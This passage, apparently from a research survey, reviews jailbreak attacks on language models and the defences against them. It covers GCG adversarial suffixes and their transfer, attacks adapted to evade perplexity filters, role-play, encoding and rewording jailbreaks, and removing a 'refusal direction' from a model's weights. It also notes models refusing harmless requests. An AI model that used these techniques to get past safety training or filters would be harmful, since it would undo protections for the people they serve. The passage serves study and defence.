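They could add losses from several models in the same way, then try the resulting suffix on commercial models whose weights they didn't have. This is the substitute-model strategy from image attacks. The paper's introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The detailed results, on 388 requests, vary more than these figures suggest. Guanaco, in the table, is another open chat model.

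| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes found on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

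The highest figures count an attack as successful if any of four suffixes worked. The PaLM-2 figures use an even looser standard, because the researchers sampled eight replies each time and needed only one to be harmful. The 2.1% figure is for Claude 2 only, and Claude 1 reached 47.9%. Asking in plain words for the same kind of opening to the reply had little effect, so the suffixes must have done more than convey that instruction.

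Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had learned from conversations with ChatGPT. If so, the suffixes transferred because the models shared learned patterns, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explained transfer between image classifiers. The suffixes could also become too specialised to the source models. In one long search, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then declined, although the loss on the source models did not get worse.

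### Thirteen open models

If the same nonsense suffix worked on every model, it would point to a weakness common to all of them, perhaps one that comes from language itself. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 open models and found that suffixes transferred inconsistently. They searched for three suffixes on each of the combinations of source models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues. They measured how much each suffix increased harmful replies, because some models answer many harmful requests without any attack. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used in the search, which should have made success easier.

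Some suffixes worked on the open models Koala, MPT and Guanaco. On six others, from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, the average rise was close to zero. Developers had trained these six for safety with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between replies to make the preferred kind more likely. The other seven had not been trained this way, and several had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies during fine-tuning. Two other automated attacks, both designed to produce more fluent text than GCG, also transferred poorly to the preference-optimised models.

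The same gap appeared when Meade and colleagues attacked each model directly. After 100 steps of search, the rate of harmful replies had risen by at least 40 percentage points for the fine-tuned models but had not risen for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 or one of the Starling models.

Ordinary safety tests would not have revealed this, because two models can refuse equally often and still differ greatly in how much effort it takes to stop them refusing. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports how often models gave harmful replies without an attack, averaged over five sets of requests. The rate was 0.2% for a model fine-tuned on Llama-2's own replies and 1.0% for the preference-optimised Starling model. Yet the search overcame the fine-tuned model's refusals within a few steps.

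Preference optimisation may not be why these models are more robust, though. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data both ways, and attacks succeeded equally quickly on the two versions. The six robust models were all larger, and human testers had also attacked several of them over long rounds. Meade and colleagues think scale and data may matter as well as the training method.

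### Why the Llama-2 figures disagree

Meade and colleagues also searched for shared suffixes directly on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, but these raised the rate of harmful replies by only 4.0 percentage points on average. Two of the three suffixes had no effect, and the third worked on about three requests out of 25. This is hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues had reported for the 7-billion-parameter version.

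Later studies that ran a separate search for each request got results in between. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attacks on 33 models. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) used 300 of the same requests and the same judge, a language model trained to recognise harmful replies. The table gives the results for GCG when the researchers searched on the model they attacked.

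| Study | Suffix | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | One per request | 56% | – | Refusal phrases |
| Zou and colleagues | Shared, on new requests | 84% | – | Refusal phrases |
| Meade and colleagues | Shared | – | 4.0 points above no attack | Llama Guard |
| Mazeika and colleagues | One per request | 32.5% | 30.0% | Trained model |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Shared | 21.2% | 11.3% | Trained model |
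| Boreiko and colleagues | One per request | 36% | 28% | Trained model |

One difference is in the requests. Zou and colleagues wrote 500, but Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours among them, so many of the supposedly new requests in the 84% test must have closely resembled ones from the search. Meade and colleagues chose theirs from a less repetitive selection, and the 400 text requests in *HarmBench* are deliberately varied. It is harder for a single suffix to work on requests that have less in common, which fits the lower figures for shared suffixes there. This difference doesn't explain why the shared suffix in the original paper did better than the separate ones.

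The judges differ even more. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. The program from the original GCG paper, which looks for stock refusal phrases, counted 64.2% of the harmless replies as successful attacks. A third of the prompts were harmless ones that a model can answer without refusing, so this error rate would probably be lower in a test containing only attacks. Llama Guard, the classifier that Meade and colleagues used, missed 60.9% of the harmful replies.

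A judge that catches only 39.1% of harmful replies would record the 11.3% in the table as about 4.4%, close to the 4.0% that Meade and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, given the three suffixes and the different set of requests. Still, the judge alone could produce a gap as large as the one between 11.3% and 4.0%.

With phrase matching, Mazeika and colleagues could also shift success rates by up to 30% just by changing how many tokens the model generated. Some replies begin by agreeing and then refuse, so a judge that sees only the beginning may count them as successes. Researchers still have no agreed measure of success. *HarmBench* counts a faulty attempt at the harmful task as a success, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) scores replies both by matching refusal phrases and with a newer version of Llama Guard.

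*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that reprints the *JailbreakBench* results, however, reports that GCG succeeded 80% of the time on Vicuna but only 3% on Llama-2. The judge that scored the attacks agreed with experts nine times in ten, so its errors can't explain much of the difference.

The per-request results are the best evidence on whether any suffix can make Llama-2 comply with a harmful request, and they show that one exists for at least about a third of requests. Meade and colleagues asked whether a search reliably finds a suffix that works on many requests and models. For Llama-2 it mostly doesn't, but they don't claim that no such suffix exists. Mazeika and colleagues found some transfer within the Llama-2 family. Suffixes they optimised jointly on Vicuna and the two smaller Llama-2 models worked on 22.1% of requests to the 70-billion-parameter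 Llama-2, which answered 2.8% harmfully with no attack.

The same suffixes succeeded at almost the same rate on one version of GPT-4, 22.0%, but that model had already given harmful replies to about 21% of the plain requests, so the attack added only about one percentage point. Zou and colleagues had told OpenAI and other developers about their results before publishing, so the developers may have trained against suffixes of this kind by then.

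### How a suffix takes over the start of the reply

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, looked inside the model for the reason a nonsense suffix affects refusal. A language model computes a vector at every token position, layer by layer. In the attention step, the vector at each position takes in information from earlier positions, more from some than from others. A suffix can influence later tokens only through attention. The user's message is followed by chat markers, and the model computes the first token of its reply from the vector at the last marker.

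The researchers produced 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and tried them on 741 requests. Although they had optimised each suffix on only one request, most worked on more than 2% of the 741, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers then took a thousand successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the final markers, which made almost all of them fail. Blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text only occasionally made an attack fail. To test whether the markers matter only because the model needs them to produce the agreeable opening, the researchers wrote the opening into the reply themselves and blocked the same connection. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the suffix does more than force the first words. In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention outputs at the markers from successful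 attacks into failed ones with the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

To measure how far a suffix dominates, they split the attention output at the last marker into the parts that come from different tokens. If **a** is the whole output in one layer and **s** is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

$$D = \frac{\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{a}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert^{2}}.$$

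The scores for all tokens add up to 1, so D is roughly the suffix's share of the output. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other additions the researchers tried, including random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In some layers, nearly all of the output came from the suffix and almost none from the harmful request.

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and the share of requests a suffix worked on was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The correlation is moderate, but it also held among prompts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks. The researchers also cut the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's message to the final markers to a tenth of their size. This lowered GCG's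 success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, and lowered scores on general tests by at most 2.2 points.

The model seems to refuse only if the request influences the final markers, and a strong suffix seems to displace that influence. (Suffixes also weaken the refusal direction, which a later section explains.) The model can still take in the request once the reply is under way, because each new token attends to the earlier text, and this is presumably how the answer stays on topic. Most of the analysis covers one small model, and it measures how much a suffix contributes at the markers but doesn't identify what that contribution represents.

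### Filtering out nonsense

A string that looks like nonsense to a person should also look improbable to a language model, and a program can measure this. The perplexity of a text with n tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent text has low perplexity, and random tokens can raise it into the thousands or higher.

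Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a filter based on this idea within two months of the GCG paper (*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, 2023). They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request without a suffix, so that only adding a suffix could trigger the filter. It caught nearly every GCG prompt on five models. A second version, which checked the text in short stretches, did at least as well.

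To test the filter against an attacker who knows about it, Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to GCG's loss. As the weight on this term grew, the attack soon worked no better than the plain harmful requests. Shorter suffixes were harder to catch, but only about a third of the best ones got past the second filter. In image recognition, attackers who add a defence to the objective usually defeat it easily. Jain and colleagues thought this difference might mean that simple defences would last longer for text, but they warned that a better text search could change this. The filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

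The advantage did not last. Boreiko and colleagues built a simpler filter, which counts how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text and blocks only 0.1% of normal writing. Like the earlier filter, it stopped almost all GCG suffixes that took no account of it. But they then adapted the attack by excluding every swap that would have failed the filter, rather than by making the search trade fluency against success. GCG's average success rate over ten models then fell only from 28% to 24%, and on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 from 36% to 24%.

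The average success rate of a stronger attack, which combines a handwritten prompt with a suffix found by random search, fell from 89% to 82%. Boreiko and colleagues also ran this attack on Llama-2 against filters that, like Jain and colleagues' filter, use the model's own perplexity. It succeeded just as often as against the pair-counting filter but needed about four and a half times as much computation. They believe the earlier result had created a false sense of security.

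A stricter threshold does help. When the filter blocked 5% of normal text, even the stronger attack succeeded at most about 25% of the time on Llama-2. But the filter would block some users far more often than others. Even at the lenient setting, it rejected 29% of test requests in German and 69% in Finnish, because its counts came from a collection meant to be in English.

The same experiments show that a model can resist GCG without being robust to other attacks. GCG succeeded on only about 10% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, well below its rate on Llama-2, but the random-search attack succeeded on 95% and 97%. GCG may have done worse on the newer models because their developers had trained them on similar strings.

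### Discrete tokens and missing meaning

The discreteness of text has therefore protected language models mainly by increasing the computation that attacks require. A single gradient calculation can be enough to fool an image classifier. The version of GCG that Jain and colleagues tested used 513,000 runs of the model, and they estimated that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks. Attacks on larger models take even more. The added computation helps defenders somewhat, since it limits casual attackers and makes filters harder to get around. But each improvement in search reduces the computation needed, and an attacker can reuse a suffix once they have it.

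It is less clear whether the suffixes mean anything to the model. They could contain faint learned patterns, like those Ilyas and colleagues found in images, or they could act more like a jamming signal that drowns out the request. The attention results suggest jamming, but a pattern that means something to the model might also dominate attention.

Two other defences tested by Jain and colleagues show that these suffixes depend heavily on their exact tokens. When ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before Vicuna saw it, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. The paraphrase usually kept the request and dropped the suffix. Splitting tokens into smaller pieces, without changing any letters, reduced success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. An ordinary sentence keeps its meaning through both changes, so whatever a suffix conveys is much more fragile than ordinary meaning.

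Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to refuse requests with nonsense suffixes, while GCG kept producing new suffixes against it. GCG's success rate was 5.5%, compared with 69.5% on a similar model without this training. A fixed set of handwritten jailbreaks also succeeded much less often, at 13.6% compared with 66.0%. The training helped much less against attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in readable English. One of these attacks succeeded on 48.0% of requests, compared with 58.8% on the model without the training, and another on 60.8%, compared with 66.5%.

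## Jailbreaks written in ordinary language

Jailbreaks in readable English work because a chat model is supposed to act on what it reads. Unlike the altered pixels in an adversarial image, a sentence can give an order, assign a role or describe a situation in which the usual answer would be wrong, and developers train models to respond to all of these. For example, the right answer to a question about a fatal dose may depend on whether the person asking is a nurse, which the model cannot verify.

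*SoK*, a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 34 jailbreak methods. In 23 of them, the attacker rewrites the prompt as a whole instead of searching over individual tokens, and none of the 23 requires access to the model's weights.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why these prompts work. Both start from the observation that a jailbreak gets a model to use an ability it has, whereas an image attack makes a classifier give a wrong answer.

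They call the first explanation competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a chatbot has learned never to reveal how detective novels end. A user asks how one ends and also asks the chatbot to begin its reply enthusiastically. The second request is harmless, and training penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it begins enthusiastically. In the text the model first learned from, people who begin that way rarely go on to refuse, so the most likely continuation is the novel's ending.

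The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so the model may be able to read a format in which it has never practised refusing. In the same example, the user might write the question in a simple code. The model can answer because it learned the code from web text, but its training to keep endings secret used only questions in plain language.

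Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the formula that developers optimise. In a common form of safety training, a second model scores replies, and the developer trains the chat model to earn high scores without moving far from its earlier behaviour. Leaving out a further term that rewards ordinary text prediction, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \Big],$$

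where x is the prompt, y the reply, r the score, π the model in training, π₀ the model before this stage, and β the price of moving away from it. Wei and colleagues argue that this trade-off remains however large the model is.

The formula allows a further step that they do not take. Its exact solution makes each reply's probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). If a refusal scores Δ higher than an answer, then after training

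$$\frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi(\text{refusal})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{answer})}{\pi_0(\text{refusal})} \times e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model is equally likely to answer or refuse, and training divides the odds of an answer by a thousand. If an enthusiastic opening makes an answer ten thousand times likelier than a refusal in the original model, the odds after training are still ten to one in favour of answering. Attacks that use competing objectives raise the original model's odds of answering. Attacks that use mismatched generalisation shrink Δ, because nothing in training taught the model to prefer refusal in that format. This is only a rough picture, since real training does not reach the exact solution, especially on unfamiliar prompts. But it suggests why developers can't simply raise Δ. If the scores don't reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones, raising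 Δ will also make the model refuse more of the harmless ones.

### Thirty prompts on three models

To test their explanations, Wei and colleagues wrote or collected 30 prompting methods, including controls, and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 1.3 through the ordinary chat interface. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, which the developers' training should have covered. They labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. The table shows some of the results.

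| Method | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction to open with an enthusiastic phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Control: instruction to open with a plain greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in code | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in code | 9% | 0% |
| A role-play prompt popular online | 75% | 0% |
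| Best combination of methods | 94% | 84% |
| Any of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

The controls show that the content of the added instructions matters, though with 32 requests the difference between 22% and 6% is only seven successes versus two. Simple methods were far more effective when combined. To check whether they had tuned the combinations to the 32 requests, Wei and colleagues tried the three best methods on 317 new requests they had not looked at beforehand. Both GPT-4 and Claude refused these requests when asked directly. One combined prompt succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

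The role-play prompt failed completely on Claude, which probably had training against harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless question in the same role-play framing, and it was still vulnerable to other methods. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave mostly unintelligible or off-topic replies to coded requests because it couldn't read the code. This fits mismatched generalisation, since the attack works only on a model with the relevant ability. The researchers could not see how any of the three models had been trained, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect.

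Safety-trained models can also fail to refuse harmful requests in plain English. In Golchin and Wetter's *Intent Laundering* (2026), ten models answered an average of 3.86% of a standard set of harmful requests as written, but 87.54% once neutral wording replaced the alarming words. These models seem to have learned to react to alarming language more reliably than to harmful purposes.

### No agreed meaning for a small change

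Researchers studying adversarial images could compare results because they all used the same limit on how much a picture may change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that jailbreak research has no such limit, since a harmful reply is a failure however much the prompt differs from the original request.

It is also unclear how anyone would measure closeness. The number of changed words is a poor measure, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a translation can change every word and preserve it. Comparing meanings would be more useful, but a request with a fictional excuse does mean something different from the bare request, and some excuses are good. Researchers also can't count every harmful output as a successful attack. Rando and colleagues mention the user who supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness.

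Without a limit on what an attacker can write, the defender has no defined worst case to train against or prove anything about. Programs find stronger attacks on image classifiers than any that people devise, but Rando and colleagues found that human experts were still producing the strongest attacks on language models.

Comparing the success rates of jailbreaks and image attacks directly is misleading. The best robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of attacked pictures, and each of those pictures lies within a tiny, known distance of a real one. A 94% success rate for a jailbreak shows only that failures exist somewhere in the space of possible prompts, not that language models are more brittle than image classifiers. The closest counterpart to an image attack is a change to the prompt that preserves both its meaning and the correct response. Encoding a request comes close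 to this, but putting a story around it usually does not, because the story may be a real reason to answer differently.

### Attacks on cognition and gaps in training

Jacob Pfau made a similar distinction in a short post, *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*. Pfau uses "cognition attack" to mean an attack that exploits how a particular model computes. A capable model contains many generally useful mechanisms, and an unusual input can combine them in harmful ways. Pfau's examples are suffixes found by GCG, coded requests and attacks that steer the model's activations directly.

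A generalisation attack exploits what training left unspecified. Pfau imagines someone who asks for help building a bomb and says they will be killed unless they get it. Training on ordinary questions and answers doesn't determine what the model should do, because many rules would fit all the training examples but give different answers in this case.

Pfau predicts that as models improve, more ordinary training data and more exploration should steadily reduce generalisation failures, but their effect on cognition attacks is less clear. Pfau also predicts that rewording or filtering the input should help against many cognition attacks but do little about generalisation failures. A paraphrase of the bomb request, for example, would still contain the threat. The post reports no experiments, but the second prediction agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing removed nearly all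 the effect of GCG suffixes. The first prediction is harder to check because developers add both ordinary conversations and examples of known jailbreaks to their data, and an improvement could come from either.

Many attacks fit both categories. Pfau treats coded requests as an attack on cognition, while Wei and colleagues treat them as a gap in the coverage of safety training. Decoding the request before the model answers is the kind of remedy Pfau recommends for cognition attacks, but adding coded requests to the safety training would probably work too. An instruction to open enthusiastically also fits both categories, because training left open how much weight a request about style should have, and the attack depends on the model continuing a text one token at a time. Pfau's distinction is therefore more useful for choosing a remedy than for classifying attacks. Even GCG, the clearest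 cognition attack, became less effective against a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained on its suffixes, although these were attack data and not the ordinary data that Pfau had in mind.

### Conflicts between norms

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Millière (2025) offers an explanation of the failures that Pfau classes under generalisation. Developers generally aim for models that are helpful, honest and harmless. These norms can conflict by requiring two actions that cannot both be performed. For example, helping a user or telling the truth may cause harm. Millière recognises that attackers can also disguise a request, give examples of bad behaviour to copy, or assign the model a role, but he argues that the most effective and persistent jailbreaks exploit conflicts between norms. Some make refusal seem to have bad consequences, so that the model prioritises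 helpfulness. Others make harmlessness seem irrelevant, often by using fiction.

One of Millière's examples is a student who needs a practice partner for a school debate and asks the model to argue for a hateful position without reservations. A referee had suggested that such attacks succeed because models don't notice when a story is absurd. Millière replies that this story isn't absurd, and that the conflict between helping the student and producing hate speech would remain even if it were true. Models can also usually recognise far-fetched stories as odd when asked directly.

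People often face such conflicts. Millière uses W. D. Ross's distinction between a prima facie duty, which can be outweighed, and what a person ought to do all things considered. For example, someone who has promised to be somewhere may have to break the promise to prevent an accident. People often react first from habit or emotion, but they can notice the conflict, stop, and weigh the two duties. Con artists exploit the same conflicts, for example by posing as a colleague who urgently needs access to a file. They succeed mostly when the victim is hurried, stressed or overloaded and does not stop to think.

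Current training, Millière argues, gives models no such capacity. It rewards particular responses to particular kinds of prompts, which generalises from a question about bombs to one about missiles but not to a cleverly framed conflict. The harmful abilities also remain in the model, and a little further training can bring them back. When two trained tendencies conflict, the wording of the prompt determines which is stronger, and that one decides the reply. This is what he means by shallow alignment. (A later section uses the phrase "shallow safety alignment" for a narrower finding about the first tokens of a reply.)

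The comparison with people is the weakest step because it relies on psychological research for people and example attacks for models, without giving both the same test. People also have protections unrelated to moral reasoning. An employee can call a colleague back to check who they are, and will remember a caller who tries many different stories in one afternoon. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh can do neither. Golchin and Wetter's result also suggests that many attacks may succeed because the model does not detect that the request is harmful, in which case it has no conflict to resolve.

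Millière answers three objections. The first is that developers could make models robust by modifying their internal activations, without giving them any capacity to deliberate. He replies that attackers have got around such methods, which also make models refuse many more harmless requests. The second is that people can deliberate and still get tricked. He replies that this happens mainly when deliberation fails, and that officials trained to handle secrets are very hard to deceive. A machine need not suffer from tiredness or time pressure, so it could in principle do better than people. The third is that some attacks would work even against a model that deliberated perfectly. He agrees, but thinks those attacks are easier to stop, since a classifier can detect strings of meaningless tokens. This is too optimistic, because Boreiko and colleagues got GCG past their filter with only a small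 drop in its success rate.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models are an obvious test of Millière's argument because they do deliberate, at least in writing, by producing intermediate steps before their final answer. Millière tried several of his prompts on DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025. Sometimes the reasoning included a safety concern, but the answer was still harmful. In other cases the answer was a refusal, but the reasoning already contained the dangerous information. He also found that a prompt could get the model to write forbidden content as part of assessing whether that content was permissible.

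According to Millière, real deliberation requires a model to detect a conflict between norms, judge how much each one matters in the situation, resolve the conflict in a principled way, and act on the result. R1 often failed at the last step. But developers had trained R1 mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and Millière thought that training a model to reason about safety was more promising.

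OpenAI had already begun to do this with o1, its first family of reasoning models, and *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gave a model many prompts, each with the relevant written safety rules, and collected the reasoning and answers. It removed the rules from the prompts before training on this data, so the model had to learn the rules and how to apply them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which a scoring model that could see the rules rewarded good answers.

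OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. In one published example, a user encoded a request for help evading the police, using a simple letter-substitution code. The model decoded it, recognised the trick, and refused. GPT-4 had usually failed to read the same code in Wei and colleagues' tests, and they had warned that later models would learn to read it before learning to refuse harmful requests written in it. In this example, o1 applied a rule learned in plain language to the decoded text. But this is a single example that OpenAI chose, and Millière notes that o1 still failed against 28% of attacks on one standard jailbreak test.

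### When longer reasoning helps

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how long two early o1 models reasoned and measured how often attacks succeeded. Many of their tests had an unambiguous rule. For example, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. With more reasoning, the success rate of such attacks often fell towards zero, even though the models had not been trained against them and some altered the input vectors directly, which Pfau would presumably call an attack on cognition.

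For harmful requests, however, longer reasoning did not reliably stop an automated attacker, which often found a wording for which an answer was not clearly against the rules. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but cannot remove an ambiguity in the law. The finding supports Millière's proposal but also raises a difficulty for it. Deliberation can settle a conflict between norms only if the model has some basis for deciding which should prevail, and in the hardest cases the developers may not have decided.

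Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same contrast in open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000, QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in a document about 75% of the time, up from about 35%, as the prompt had explicitly told it to do. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to the models' answers to harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length. But longer reasoning made the models 20% to 40% less robust on the same requests when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning for harmful content instead of the answer. The leak that Millière had seen in a few examples was therefore a general pattern.

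Such differences may arise because extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, as *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes. If so, extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust.

### Whether the reasoning decides the answer

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested more directly whether reasoning models deliberate about harmful requests. For each of four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, they trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of the reasoning. Given one request that the model would go on to refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier picked out the refused one 84% to 95% of the time. The text of the first token predicted almost nothing about whether the model would refuse.

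Many requests are easy enough that even careful reasoning would lead to the expected verdict, so an early prediction of the verdict doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect. Ri and colleagues therefore also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed, no model became both safer on harmful requests and more helpful on harmless ones.

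They then looked at places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards an answer, which occurred in only 15% to 34% of the reasoning texts. The researchers cut the reasoning off just before and just after each switch and generated a hundred answers from each point. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no significant effect on whether the model refused. Most of the others moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation does occur, but rarely.

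Training on safety reasoning did not fix this. One method reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B answered from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. With other combinations of method and model, the trained model either answered more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, or got worse on both measures. Much of the apparent gain in safety was a general shift towards refusal, as expected from the formula for the odds of an answer when Δ grows for both harmful and harmless requests.

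Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models of up to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning written by stronger models. Even when a trained model's single reply to a harmful request was unsafe, often more than half of eight sampled replies to that request were safe. The unsafe replies also had activations closer to those of the model before safety training. Attack success fell by 28% to 35% on average across three tests when they chose the reply whose activations differed most from the original model's, and the benefit persisted after reinforcement learning. The trained models had learned to write safety reasoning, but their older tendencies still sometimes determined the reply, which is close to Millière's description of competing dispositions.

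None of these open models is a fair substitute for o1. OpenAI rewarded its models for applying the rules well, while most of the methods Ri and colleagues tested train a model to imitate good examples of safety reasoning. That may be why OpenAI reported gains on both harmful and harmless requests, while the open models mostly improved on one and got worse on the other. The difference could also come from model size or the choice of test requests. Outside researchers can't repeat Ri and colleagues' measurements on o1 because OpenAI has not published its weights.

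## Refusal and a single direction in the model's activations

Ri and colleagues could predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, before it had written any reasoning. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, changed the activations to see how this affected refusal. They tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in activation space that they could remove to make the model answer harmful requests, or add to make it refuse harmless ones.

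Later work has complicated both this finding and the inference that safety training is superficial. The finding looks like strong evidence for that inference because a single subtraction is enough to remove refusal.

### Finding the direction and taking it out

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and recorded its activation, a vector of a few thousand numbers, at the chat markers between the request and the reply. The difference between the two averages is a candidate for the refusal direction:

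$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Each combination of layer and marker gives a candidate direction. The researchers tried all of these on a few dozen further requests and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on while changing little else.

To remove the direction, they scaled **r** to length 1, which gives **r̂**, and subtracted from each activation **x** whatever part of it lies along **r̂**:

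$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that harmful requests averaged (6, 4) and harmless ones (2, 1). Then **r** = (4, 3), which has length 5, so **r̂** = (0.8, 0.6). A harmful request with activation (5, 5) has 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 units of the direction, and removing them gives

$$(5, 5) - 7 \times (0.8,\, 0.6) = (-0.6,\, 0.8).$$

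The result has no component along **r̂**, because 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and its perpendicular component is unchanged. The same subtraction moves both averages to (0.24, −0.32). Individual requests still differ, but this vector no longer separates harmful from harmless requests on average. Adding **r** instead moves the average harmless request from (2, 1) to (6, 4), the original harmful average.

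Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token position so that later layers could not reintroduce it. When they added the direction, they did so at only one layer. Permanently editing the model's weights can achieve exactly the same effect as the removal, and costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Effects on refusal and on everything else

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe replies. Gemma 7B refused even to list the health benefits of yoga when the direction was added, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

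General ability hardly changed. For the largest model of each family, scores on three common tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions are about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics a model might refuse to discuss.

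The effect also depended on the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. The table gives attack success rates on 159 requests from *HarmBench*, with GCG for comparison.

| Model | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
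| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | – |

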